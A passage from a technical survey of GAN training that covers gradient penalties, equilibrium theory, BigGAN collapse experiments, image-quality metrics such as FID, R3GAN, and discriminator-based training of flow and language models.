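and every positive γ makes their real parts negative. The last column below assumes that the generator starts close to the data and the discriminator starts flat.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Time for the generator's error to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | never |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50i | about 46 |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | about 8 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | about 92 |

At γ = 0.1 the friction is weak, and the two networks circle the equilibrium more than three times while the error falls tenfold. The rotation disappears at γ = 1. At γ = 10 the penalty keeps the discriminator's slope at about −θ/20, which is so flat that the generator gets little gradient and moves towards the data more slowly than at γ = 0.1.

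Convergence also depends on the learning rate. For γ below 1, simultaneous updates with learning rate h converge only if h is less than 4γ. With γ = 0.01, training at a learning rate of 0.1 would spiral outwards despite the penalty. At γ = 10 the limit is about 0.2, because larger steps make the discriminator overshoot. None of these numbers carry over to real networks, where designers find γ by trial. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), which trains a GAN as a baseline, settled on a penalty weight that falls steadily from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

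Mescheder and colleagues proved that, for general GANs, either penalty makes training converge at least linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof applies if training starts close enough to equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. It also assumes the generator can reproduce the data exactly and the discriminator can detect any departure from it. Huang and colleagues extended the result to the pairing loss. Both proofs are local, so they don't cover early training, when R1 alone can fail in practice.

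Adding random noise to real and generated samples has a similar effect to a gradient penalty. In the Dirac-GAN, noise with variance σ² gives the same eigenvalues as a penalty with γ = σ²/2, so the best-behaved case, γ = 1, corresponds to a variance of 2. A penalty provides this damping without blurring the images, but it requires more computation because the loss contains a gradient that training must differentiate again. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses both R1 and R2 and estimates the slopes with finite differences, by comparing scores at nearby points.

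### Why a slope of 1 does not settle

The penalty that Gulrajani and colleagues introduced for Wasserstein GANs also acts on the slope, but it pulls the slope towards 1. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) writes it as

λ · (average of (‖∇s(x̃)‖ − 1)²)

where x̃ is a random point on the line between a real sample and a generated one. The weight λ here has nothing to do with eigenvalues.

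In the Dirac-GAN this penalty becomes λ(|ψ| − 1)², which is lowest at ψ = 1 or ψ = −1. When the generator is exactly on the data, at θ = 0, either slope pushes it away at full strength. To push it back, the discriminator's slope must change sign, passing through ψ = 0, where the penalty has a local maximum. The two players' updates are never both zero. The survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that the generator's update should vanish once its samples match the data, and that the easiest way to arrange this is a discriminator with zero slope there.

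The hard limit on slope in the original Wasserstein GAN has the same flaw. The best discriminator jumps from one extreme slope to the other as θ crosses zero, and a fixed number of discriminator updates can't follow the jump. Mescheder and colleagues prove that training the Dirac-GAN this way generally does not converge, although it would if the discriminator reached its optimum before each generator update.

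Gulrajani and colleagues' penalty nevertheless worked in practice, and Mescheder and colleagues did not settle why. Presumably a generator that keeps moving slightly around a good solution still makes good pictures. In Mescheder and colleagues' comparison on simple two-dimensional data, with four datasets and six architectures, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than both unpenalised training and the slope-1 penalty. The gap was larger on images, where unpenalised training quickly led to mode collapse on the hardest datasets, while R1 gave stable training on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

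### Giving the discriminator more steps or a higher learning rate

Designers often let the discriminator take several steps for each generator step, or give it a higher learning rate. The two methods are nearly equivalent when the steps are small. Either should bring the discriminator closer to the ideal one that the theory assumes.

On the unpenalised Dirac-GAN, neither extra discriminator steps nor a faster-learning discriminator helps. In the analysis by Mescheder and colleagues, the two networks keep circling at a learning rate of 0.1 even with a thousand discriminator steps per generator step, because the extra steps only make them rotate faster. A faster discriminator does help when there is a weak penalty. With γ = 0.1, making the discriminator learn five times faster raises the rate of decay from 0.05 to 0.25. With γ = 10, the same change makes almost no difference, because the penalty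 holds the slope down. A faster discriminator can therefore make a weak penalty more effective, but it can't replace the penalty.

### Which equilibrium to aim for

A better reason to favour the discriminator concerns where training ends up. Farnia and Ozdaglar's examples of GANs without a Nash equilibrium all involve a generator that can't match the data. An equilibrium does exist when the generator can match it, but matching a finite training set exactly would be overfitting, and they point out that the normalisation in good generators usually prevents an exact match. A Nash equilibrium is therefore guaranteed mainly for generators that overfit.

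Jin and colleagues instead propose targeting the local minimax point, a local version of a Stackelberg equilibrium. At such a point, the second player can't improve its result with a small change, and neither can the first player if the second responds with its best nearby reply. Local minimax points include every local Nash equilibrium and some other points.

One of their examples is f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², where x minimises and y maximises. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0, moving x in either direction lowers f. But it is a local minimax point, because the best response to any x is y = 2.5x, which raises f to 5.25x², above its value of 0 at the origin.

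Whether training converges to the origin depends on the players' relative learning rates. For very small steps, the eigenvalues show that the pair circles the origin if both players learn at the same rate, spirals away if x learns faster, and spirals in if y does. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the second player's rate grows relative to the first's, the stable resting points of gradient training become exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the payoff has no curvature in some direction of the second player's parameters. The unpenalised Dirac-GAN lacks this curvature, which R1 would supply, so a faster discriminator doesn't make it converge.

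Local minimax points need not exist either. A global Stackelberg solution always exists when the payoff is continuous and the choices are closed and bounded, but the gradients may not vanish there. For f = 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π, the first player's best move is x = 0, and the second player then does equally well at y = π and y = −π. At either point, the gradient still pushes x away from 0. The second player's best reply jumps from one point to the other as x crosses 0, and the same kind of jump destabilizes the Wasserstein version of the Dirac-GAN.

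Farnia and Ozdaglar define a target between the two, which they call a proximal equilibrium. They replace the payoff V(G, D) with the best value the discriminator could reach nearby:

max over D′ of V(G, D′) − k‖D′ − D‖²

A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that a very large k gives the original game and its Nash equilibria, while k near zero gives the Stackelberg version. On f = xy, the best nearby reply is y + x/(2k), and the new payoff is xy + x²/(4k). The extra term damps the first player's movement, so a game that circled now converges. For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the generator closest to the data is a proximal equilibrium.

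### Averaging the weights

If the parameters circle a good solution, their average lies near that solution. For example, if a program runs the alternating updates on xy and keeps a running average that takes 1% from the newest point and 99% from the old average, the average settles into a circle about a tenth as wide as the parameters' own. Averaging takes almost no extra computation and doesn't affect training, because neither network's updates use the averaged copy.

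In convex-concave games, there are convergence guarantees for the average of each player's strategies over training. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) studies games like matching pennies, in which each player randomizes over a finite set of moves. If every move has some probability at equilibrium, the error of the averaged strategies under alternating updates falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps. Simultaneous updates appear limited to 1/√T, so cutting the error tenfold would take a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for alternating updates.

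This argument does not hold for neural networks. It requires the payoff at an average to be at least as good as the average payoff, which convexity ensures. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) notes that averaging has no guaranteed benefit in games without that property. Averaging two good generators with very different weights may produce a useless one. Averaging over recent steps is safer because those weights are close together, and Huang and colleagues keep the moving average that StyleGAN2 used. A designer should still check the unaveraged generator occasionally, since the average can look stable while the game is still circling.

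### How hard equilibria are to compute

None of these rules is guaranteed to work for arbitrary networks, as the complexity results described earlier imply. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) considers a modest target, a pair (x, y) from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a pair always exists if δ is small enough relative to ε, but may not if δ covers the whole range of choices. For instance, (x − y)² has no equilibrium when both numbers must lie between 0 and 1, because the player choosing x always tries to match y, while the player choosing y always tries to move away from x.

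Daskalakis and colleagues proved that when δ is small enough to guarantee a solution, finding one is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general. They also proved that any method that uses only function values and gradients needs exponentially many of them in the worst case.

Their proof did not cover GANs, because it used joint constraints, in which the values open to one player depend on what the other has chosen. In a GAN, any generator weights can be paired with any discriminator weights. This gap was serious because, when the payoff is concave for the second player, the problem is tractable if each player has separate limits but hard under joint constraints. The gap remained until 2026, when Bernasconi, Castiglioni and others showed that the original hardness result also holds with separate limits.

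Gradient descent on one loss has a potential, a quantity that improves at every step, so the search can't return to an earlier point. Bernasconi and Castiglioni also prove that a game combining descent and ascent is a pure fixed-point problem with no such quantity, which is consistent with these methods' tendency to cycle.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove PPAD-hardness even for simple payoffs, in which each term contains either one variable or the product of two different ones, and each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reaches a similar result through zero-sum games between two teams, in which the payoffs are sums of two-player games. If every product pairs one player's variable with the other's, as in xy, the game is bilinear and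 several of the rules above solve it. The difficulty starts when a player's own variables multiply each other, as the weights in successive layers of a network do.

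## Keeping the generator and discriminator in balance

People training an ordinary GAN usually run into one of a few problems. The discriminator may become so much better than the generator that its gradient becomes useless or explodes, or it may memorise the training images. The generator may start producing less varied images, or it may keep switching from one kind of image to another as the discriminator learns to reject each one.

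### When one network gets too far ahead

BigGAN is the best-documented case of GANs becoming unstable as they grow. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan trained it on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs, with eight times the batch size of earlier work and two to four times as many parameters (*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, 2018). BigGAN lowered the best Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower is better) from 18.65 to 7.4.

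The baseline network trained for a million steps without trouble at batch sizes up to 1,024. At 2,048, it collapsed after 732,000 steps, or after about 295,000 with layers 50% wider. Sample quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps, so Brock and colleagues reported scores from checkpoints saved just before the collapse.

They also went back to checkpoints from before a collapse and resumed training with one thing changed:

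| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Freeze the generator | The discriminator stays stable, and its loss falls slowly towards zero |
| Freeze the discriminator | The generator collapses at once, and the discriminator's loss passes 300 (normally 0 to 3) |
| Lower the discriminator's learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the generator's learning rate | Collapse comes later, sometimes by over 100,000 steps, but quality stops improving |
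| Raise either learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Take more discriminator steps per generator step | No effect, or a later collapse and poor progress |

The generator may stop improving if the discriminator gets ahead, but training breaks down completely if the generator does. Favouring the discriminator therefore makes sense, though the last row shows that this doesn't guarantee stability.

BigGAN's discriminator loss approached zero during healthy training and jumped upwards when training collapsed, so a loss near zero does not by itself indicate a problem. It is more useful to plot the size of the gradient that reaches the generated images. If the gradient vanishes, the usual remedy is the non-saturating loss. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also recommends a least-squares loss, which applies a squared error to an unrestricted score and so avoids the flat ends of the logistic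 function. If the gradient explodes, the discriminator needs a penalty on its slope.

Brock and colleagues found another sign of collapse in the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which measures the most that the matrix can stretch its input. In a few generator layers, usually including the first, this value grew throughout training and rose sharply when training collapsed. But collapse had no consistent threshold, and capping the values did not prevent it, so their growth is a symptom and probably not the cause.

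The R1 penalty prevented the collapse but sharply lowered BigGAN's Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier labels each image confidently and the images together span many classes. The score fell by 45% at the recommended penalty strength of 10, and by 20% even at a strength of 1, the lowest at which no sudden collapse occurred. Brock and colleagues concluded that it was better to constrain the discriminator less and stop training before the collapse.

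Too strong a penalty can also harm training gradually. *EmbeddGAN* (2026), which replaces the usual discriminator with a network that maps images to points, produced faces that faded towards a grey average late in training. Lowering the R1 strength from 10 to 0.5 reduced the problem. The penalty may have squeezed the points for real images into an ever tighter cluster, leaving the generator little gradient. The Dirac-GAN slows down for a similar reason at γ = 10.

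### When the discriminator memorises the data

One test for memorisation is whether the discriminator accepts real images that were kept out of training. BigGAN's discriminators classified over 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of the held-out ones.

That second figure is odd. All the held-out images are real, so a discriminator that had learned what photographs look like should accept nearly all of them, while one that accepted only its training images should reject nearly all. In an online discussion of this puzzle, *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, one participant suggested that the discriminator's output is close to arbitrary on anything that is neither a training image nor a generated one.

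Brock and colleagues suggested how memorisation might destabilise training. Once the discriminator is confident about every real image, those images give it no gradient. Only generated images still provide one, and they push its scores down. Eventually it starts rejecting many real images and receives a large correction all at once. This would explain the spikes they saw in the discriminator's weights, but it remains a conjecture. Changing the loss so that more examples kept contributing a gradient did not prevent collapse. A smaller discriminator, or one with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), should memorise less, but both made the results worse.

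Data augmentation is more promising. It applies random flips, shifts, cut-outs and color changes to real and generated images before they reach the discriminator, so the same picture rarely appears twice in the same form. Huang and colleagues start with no augmentation, because it is unnecessary until the discriminator begins to overfit, and then raise its probability to between 0.3 and 0.55, depending on the dataset. They also cite earlier work that found another warning sign in the discriminator's slopes at real and generated images, which diverge as overfitting begins.

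More data also helps. BigGAN stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps when trained on 292 million images from Google's JFT-300M. On ImageNet, the full BigGAN model collapsed after about 165,000 steps, by which point, at 2,048 images per step, training had gone through the dataset about 260 times. Half a million steps at the same batch size cover the larger dataset only 3.5 times, so the discriminator has little chance to memorise it. This fits the memorisation theory, but Brock and colleagues report no held-out test on the larger dataset that would confirm it.

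A discriminator can memorise the training images without causing the generator to copy them. Brock and colleagues looked up the training images closest to BigGAN's samples and found that they were visibly different from the samples.

### When the generator loses variety

Extreme mode collapse is easy to see. *Generative Models* describes a GAN trained on handwritten digits that produces only 8s. Partial collapse is harder to notice, especially in a class-conditional GAN, where the user tells the generator which class to draw. Some BigGAN models produced only one or two images for certain classes but varied images for all the others. The vectors representing the collapsed classes had become very large.

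*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports the same failure in classes with few training examples. The generator's class-specific scaling factors grew abnormally as each class collapsed, while the discriminator's weights looked normal. Monitoring should therefore cover the generator and its samples class by class.

A generator can also cover every mode and still have little variety within each. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) shows this on a mixture of bell curves in two dimensions. An ordinary GAN missed some of the clusters. With R1 it reached all of them, but its samples bunched tightly inside each one. A regulariser aimed at this bunching spread the samples out but left some clusters uncovered, and only the combination with R1 fixed both problems. (The regulariser is not the pairing loss, despite the name.)

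Some remedies show the discriminator more than one sample at a time. The minibatch standard deviation trick tells it how much the images in a batch differ, so it can penalise a batch of near-duplicates. On a dataset with 1,000 modes, the trick raised the number covered by an early image GAN only from 857 to 881. Larger batches may help for a similar reason. Multiplying the batch size by eight raised BigGAN's Inception Score by 46%, and Brock and colleagues suspect this is because each batch covers more modes.

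### When the networks chase each other

Suppose again that the data are half A and half B, and the generator makes only A. The discriminator learns to reject A, so the generator switches to B, which still gets high scores. The discriminator then learns to reject B and gradually stops rejecting A, so the cycle repeats. The generator covers only half the data at any moment, although samples pooled from the whole run would cover all of it.

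Practitioners can detect this chase by feeding the generator the same noise inputs at regular intervals and comparing the pictures. In healthy training the pictures gain detail, whereas in a chase they keep turning into different things. The remedies are the same ones that damp circling in the simple games: a gradient penalty, training without momentum, and averaged weights for the final samples.

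Training has no natural end when the generator and discriminator keep adapting to each other. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) lists oscillation and the lack of a stopping criterion among the weaknesses of GANs, which it describes as no longer the usual choice for generative tasks. The engineer has to choose a checkpoint using an external score, and every available score misses some failures.

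### What the scores measure

To compute FID, a program passes real and generated images, usually 50,000 of the latter, through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It records the network's internal features for each image, then summarises each set of features by its mean μ and covariance Σ, as if it followed a bell curve. The score is the distance between the two bell curves:

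FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Precision measures the quality of generated samples, and recall measures their variety. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall in the region occupied by real data, and recall is the share of real data that falls in the region occupied by generated samples. The program estimates each region by drawing a ball around every sample, with a radius equal to the distance to about its third-nearest neighbour.

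If the modes are known classes, such as digits, a classifier can count how many of them appear in the generated samples. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can then measure how much their frequencies differ from the true ones.

A small example shows where each measure fails. Let half the data sit at −1 and half at +1, and apply the FID formula to the numbers themselves:

| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | Modes | KL |
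|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the training data | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Makes only +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Makes +1 99% of the time, −1 otherwise | 1.60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bell curve gets a perfect FID although almost none of its samples resemble the data, because FID compares only means and covariances. The 99-to-1 generator gets perfect precision and recall because both ignore how often each kind of sample appears. A generator that copies the training data looks ideal on every measure, so detecting copying requires a separate search for near-duplicates. Mode counts also ignore variety within a mode, so a generator that stored one picture per digit and used them equally often would get a perfect score.

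FID can also rank the wrong generator higher. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) measured an FID on CIFAR-10 of 1.86 for StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, and 1.96 for EDM, a diffusion model that generates images by removing noise over many steps. The GAN has the slightly better FID, but its recall is lower, at 0.467 against 0.618. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator also uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this lowers FID without making the images look better to people.

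Small differences in FID may be due to chance. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image model 25 times with different random seeds and scored ten sets of samples from each. The scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples did, so an error bar from one trained network is far too narrow. They advise treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Their models were not GANs, and GANs may vary more. Across eight seeds, the spread in BigGAN's FID was between 1% and 6.5% of the score, depending on the configuration.

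There is no safe replacement either. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested precision, recall and their successors on simple cases with known answers, such as removing nine of ten modes one at a time or all together. Every metric failed many of the tests. *Coverage*, one of those successors, counts how many real samples have a generated sample close by. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) explains that a few generated samples can be enough to cover a dense region, so the metric misses errors in frequency.

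*CADMA* (2026) proposes separate scores for missing modes and overcrowded ones. In its test on seven clusters, samples gradually moved from six clusters into the seventh. The overcrowding score rose as expected. The score for missing modes rose at first but dropped at the end, when the six clusters were empty, because it is defined to cover only regions with too few samples, not those with none. A measure designed for this failure can therefore improve as the failure becomes total, so a designer needs to use several measures and inspect the samples.

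### R3GAN and the case for two penalties

With R3GAN, Huang and colleagues tried to replace the usual tricks with one well-chosen loss. They first compared losses on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits, one per color channel, giving 1,000 equally common modes. The generator and discriminator were small networks without normalisation layers.

With the pairing loss and both R1 and R2, the generator covered all 1,000 modes, with a KL divergence of 0.078. With the classic loss and both penalties, it covered 693, with a KL divergence of 0.927. With R1 alone, training diverged early under either loss, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent this for the pairing loss.

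The classic loss covered 693 modes, and an even spread over them would give a divergence of only log(1000/693) ≈ 0.37. The actual divergence was 0.927, so much of it must come from uneven frequencies among those modes. This experiment is also better evidence for the pairing loss than the theory is, because the proof assumes fixed pairs.

R1 alone fails because it penalises the discriminator's slope only at real images. Early in training, generated images lie far from real ones, so a powerful discriminator can be flat around every real image, and incur almost no penalty, while its score changes steeply around the generated images. The generator's gradient depends on the slope there, and in the failed runs that gradient exploded. Memorisation makes this failure easier, because a discriminator that recognises each training image can be flat just around those images and steep elsewhere.

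This can't happen in the Dirac-GAN, because its discriminator has the same slope everywhere. In larger networks, R2 addresses this by penalising the slope at generated images. When Huang and colleagues used R1 and R2 together, the average squared slopes at real and generated images stayed roughly equal, even early in training.

R1 alone can still be enough for some combinations of data and network. For example, a stripped-down StyleGAN2 trained stably with it on photographs of faces. The pairing loss is also not stable by itself. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) tried relativistic losses with an older convolutional design and generally found them less stable than Wasserstein GANs. Their average FID on handwritten digits was 102 with a standard deviation of 184, so some runs must have failed badly.

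### Rebuilding StyleGAN2 step by step

A stable loss let Huang and colleagues see which parts of StyleGAN2 were still needed. They trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, at 256 × 256 pixels, and stopped each run after showing the discriminator five million real images. The discriminators had 23 to 24 million parameters and the generators had 19 to 25 million.

| Configuration | Change | FID |
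|---|---|---|
| A | StyleGAN2 as published | 7.52 |
| B | Remove ten special features, including style control and the minibatch standard deviation trick | 12.46 |
| C | Switch to the pairing loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| D | Rebuild both networks from modern residual blocks, which add their output to their input | 9.95 |
| E, part 1 | Widen the blocks, using convolutions that process channels in small groups | 7.51 |
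| E, part 2 | Make each block wider in the middle than at its ends | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for only 0.81 points of the 5.41-point improvement from B to the final configuration, and the architecture for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss made the new architecture possible by keeping training stable. The failures on StackedMNIST make this plausible, but the sequence doesn't include a run of the new architecture with the old loss, which would have tested the claim directly. The final lead over StyleGAN2 in the table is 6%, about the size of BigGAN's largest variation between seeds.

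The result is much clearer after full training: with tuned settings and 200 million images, configuration E reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Recall on the same faces was 0.49 against 0.43, so the improvement did not come from sacrificing variety. On StackedMNIST, the final architecture again covered all 1,000 modes, with a KL divergence of 0.029, while StyleGAN2 covered 940 modes with a divergence of 0.42. One rival also covered every mode but had a divergence of 1.49, which shows that a model can produce all the modes at very uneven frequencies.

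R3GAN has fewer parts than StyleGAN2 but still needs careful settings. The penalty strength starts high to smooth early training, then falls tenfold. Its final value is 15 for the faces at 256 × 256 and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. Training failed with one common 16-bit number format but worked with another. Applying the penalties only once every eight batches, a shortcut from StyleGAN2, made FID slightly worse on photographs and prevented convergence on StackedMNIST. *EmbeddGAN* suggests the same shortcut as a possible fix for its greying images, so anyone who tries it should also test it on data with countable modes.

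### Why GANs lost ground to diffusion models

By 2022, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which build an image piece by piece) had replaced GANs as the leading image generators. The usual explanation is that GANs are inherently unstable. Dhariwal and Nichol, who developed an influential diffusion model, wrote in 2021 that GANs often collapse without carefully chosen settings, which makes them hard to scale. The researcher Tom Goldstein blamed the minimax problem itself and doubted that GANs could easily have handled the huge, varied datasets used to train the new models.

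The writer Gwern disputes this in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, arguing that the evidence for instability came from old architectures on small datasets, and that BigGAN became more stable when trained on a dataset 300 times larger. In 2020, Gwern and several collaborators, working as Tensorfork, trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN on about 110 million mixed images. Neither model diverged, although StyleGAN2 produced mostly blobs and a software bug held back BigGAN. Gwern asked other researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed and received none. In Gwern's account, the people who had been scaling GANs moved on to other work and nobody replaced them.

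This evidence is suggestive but thin. The stable BigGAN run used each image only a few times, the Tensorfork runs stopped well short of good samples, and researchers seldom publicise failed runs. R3GAN's training on small ImageNet pictures is a more demanding test. It processed a billion images, or nearly 800 passes through the dataset, and at 64 × 64 pixels it reached an FID of 2.09, against 2.23 for EDM. A GAN with both penalties and augmentation can therefore avoid collapse despite heavy repetition. Huang and colleagues did not test higher-resolution ImageNet or text-to-image generation.

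In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) found that training often diverged when they enlarged their GAN without changing its settings, whereas diffusion models of similar design can keep the same settings at every size. They fixed this by halving the learning rate each time the layers doubled in width. With this rule, a version of R3GAN's loss, and a pretrained vision model to guide the discriminator, FID fell steadily, by about 27% for each doubling of training compute. Gwern had complained that no one had measured such a trend for any GAN.

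They also found that enlarging the discriminator helped more than enlarging the generator, so weakening the discriminator is not the way to balance the two networks. But the networks needn't be the same size. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a discriminator with 96 million parameters that trained a generator with 960 million, at the same learning rate. The resulting one-step model reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 × 256, while the best diffusion model in the paper's comparison, which uses hundreds of network evaluations per image, reached 1.13.

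GANs can therefore scale, but they do seem more sensitive to their settings than diffusion models. Hyun and colleagues enlarged the networks but not the dataset, so their diverging runs don't show whether more data would remove that sensitivity. The dates favour Gwern's account of the history. The pairing loss, R1 and R2 all existed by 2018, before diffusion models took over, but R3GAN combined them only years later. A loss of interest explains that delay better than a technical barrier does, although GANs' reputation for instability probably contributed to the loss of interest.

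## Using a discriminator to train flow models and language models

Diffusion models displaced GANs, but discriminators are still used in other training schemes. Many of the best image models that generate in a few steps rely on an adversarial loss for final refinement, and since 2025 several groups have used discriminators to train language models. Both uses required changes to the original GAN game. Image generators needed a loss that picks out a single target, and language models needed the discriminator's score as a reward.

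### Giving the generator one map to learn

A flow model turns noise into an image through many small moves. Its training data determine each move, because the network trains on real images blended with noise in known proportions and learns the average direction from the noise to the image. A GAN's loss, by contrast, depends only on whether the generator makes the right images in the right proportions, not on which noise turns into which image.

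Suppose the noise and the data are each −1 or +1 with equal probability. A generator that copies its input matches the data distribution perfectly, and so does one that flips the sign, so no discriminator can distinguish between them. With continuous noise, infinitely many generators can match the data. *Adversarial Flow Models*, which a ByteDance team released in November 2025, argues that the generator keeps drifting between these solutions during training, and that this is one of the main reasons GANs are hard to train.

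The team's remedy is to charge the generator for moving its input:

λ · E[‖G(z) − z‖²] / n

where n is the number of values in an image, and the noise z must have the same number. In the example, copying costs nothing and flipping costs 4, so copying wins. More generally, a result called Brenier's theorem guarantees that when the noise follows a bell curve, exactly one map reproduces the data at the lowest squared cost. The generator then has a fixed target, as a flow model does.

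The charge also pushes the generator to return its input noise unchanged, so its weight λ has to be tuned and then reduced. The team tested this on a standard transformer with 130 million parameters. Without the charge, training diverged at all three gradient-penalty strengths, with an FID above 170 after 20 passes through ImageNet. With the middle penalty, FID was 54 at λ = 0.2 and 157 at λ = 0.5. Over 100 passes, keeping λ at 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, while gradually lowering it to 0.01 gave 8.5.

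This is good evidence that the penalty stabilizes training for an unmodified transformer, but weaker evidence that drift is the general cause of GAN failure, since R3GAN and the transformer GANs of Hyun and colleagues trained without one, using modified architectures.

Anyone copying the method needs to rescale the discriminator's gradient to a constant average size, as the team does, because its size otherwise varies with the architecture and the penalty, which would upset its balance with the charge. They also need to keep the noise out of the discriminator's input. Training draws real images and noise independently, so if the noise were included, the "real" examples would pair every noise sample with every image. No single map can produce all those pairs, and training oscillates or diverges.

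### One-step image generation with and without an opponent

The largest standard model, XL/2, has 28 layers and reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels with a single pass through the network. Deeper versions did better by running the same layers two or four times within that pass:

| Model | Generator parameters | Trained discriminator | One-pass FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 166 million | Yes | 2.30 |
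| Adversarial flow, 28 layers | 673 million | Yes | 2.38 |
| Adversarial flow, 56 layers | 675 million | Yes | 2.08 |
| Adversarial flow, 112 layers | 675 million | Yes | 1.94 |
| W-Flow, B/2 | 133 million | No | 1.52 |
| W-Flow, XL/2 | 679 million | No | 1.29 |

The 28-layer result was a record only among models with the same architecture and compressed image format. StyleGAN-XL, which works directly on pixels, was already slightly better. Most of the gain from depth comes from extra computation, because the 28-layer design scored 2.11 with two passes and about 2.02 with four.

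The penalty doesn't stop the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator. When training stalled, the team reloaded an older copy of the discriminator, picked by hand from a few. This worked surprisingly well. Optimistic updates and unequal learning rates, though attractive in theory, did not help.

W-Flow, which Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, introduced in May 2026, has no trained discriminator at all. Each training step works as follows:

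1. The generator makes two batches of images, and the program draws a batch of real ones.
2. An optimal-transport algorithm matches the first generated batch to the real batch, giving every real image its full share of the matches. It then matches the first generated batch to the second.
3. Each generated image gets a direction, which is the average of its real matches minus the average of its generated matches.
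4. The generator takes a gradient step towards making the slightly shifted images, which stay fixed as targets during the step.

With exact matching, the directions all become zero only when the generated distribution equals the real one. Every real image must receive its share of the matching, so rare kinds of image keep pulling generated images toward them. On face data with 95% older adults and 5% children, W-Flow still produced children, while another method with hand-designed attraction and repulsion dropped them almost entirely. W-Flow needs the second generated batch because, with only one, each image matches itself. In a small test, using only one batch raised FID from 7.1 to 17.6.

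W-Flow still relies on a learned measure of similarity, because it makes these comparisons in the features of a frozen, pretrained encoder. The adversarial flow models used no such encoder. W-Flow's B/2 and L/2 versions also trained for up to 1,280 epochs, against 125 for adversarial flow XL/2. The gap between 1.29 and 2.38 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training against a discriminator.

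A frozen encoder can't overpower the generator, but like a frozen discriminator it has fixed errors that a generator could exploit. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reports that a model trained directly on a Fréchet distance scored better than real photographs in some feature spaces by gaming one of them. Small differences between FIDs near 1 therefore say little about the pictures. (If several passes are allowed, *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) has already gone lower.)

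### Speeding up and refining existing models

Discriminators also help to distill diffusion models, which means training a fast student model to do in a few steps what a teacher model does in many. If the student is trained only to copy the teacher's output for each noise input, its images tend to blur, because it can't match the teacher exactly and averaging keeps its error low. A discriminator penalises this blur because averaged images don't look real. *TAD* (2026) describes adversarial diffusion distillation as combining guidance from the teacher with feedback from the discriminator.

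A discriminator can also improve an already trained flow model. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual squared error with a learned discriminator in a final stage of training. For SiT, a large flow model, FID fell from 8.26 to 3.63 without guidance, a common technique that pushes samples towards their class, and from 2.06 to 1.53 with it. A second model, JiT, improved much less with guidance, from 1.86 to 1.80, so a discriminator and guidance seem to correct some of the same faults.

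### From imitation learning to text

An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient because a small change to a pixel changes the discriminator's score slightly. A language model chooses whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no gradient passes back through that choice. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score, not the discriminator's gradient.

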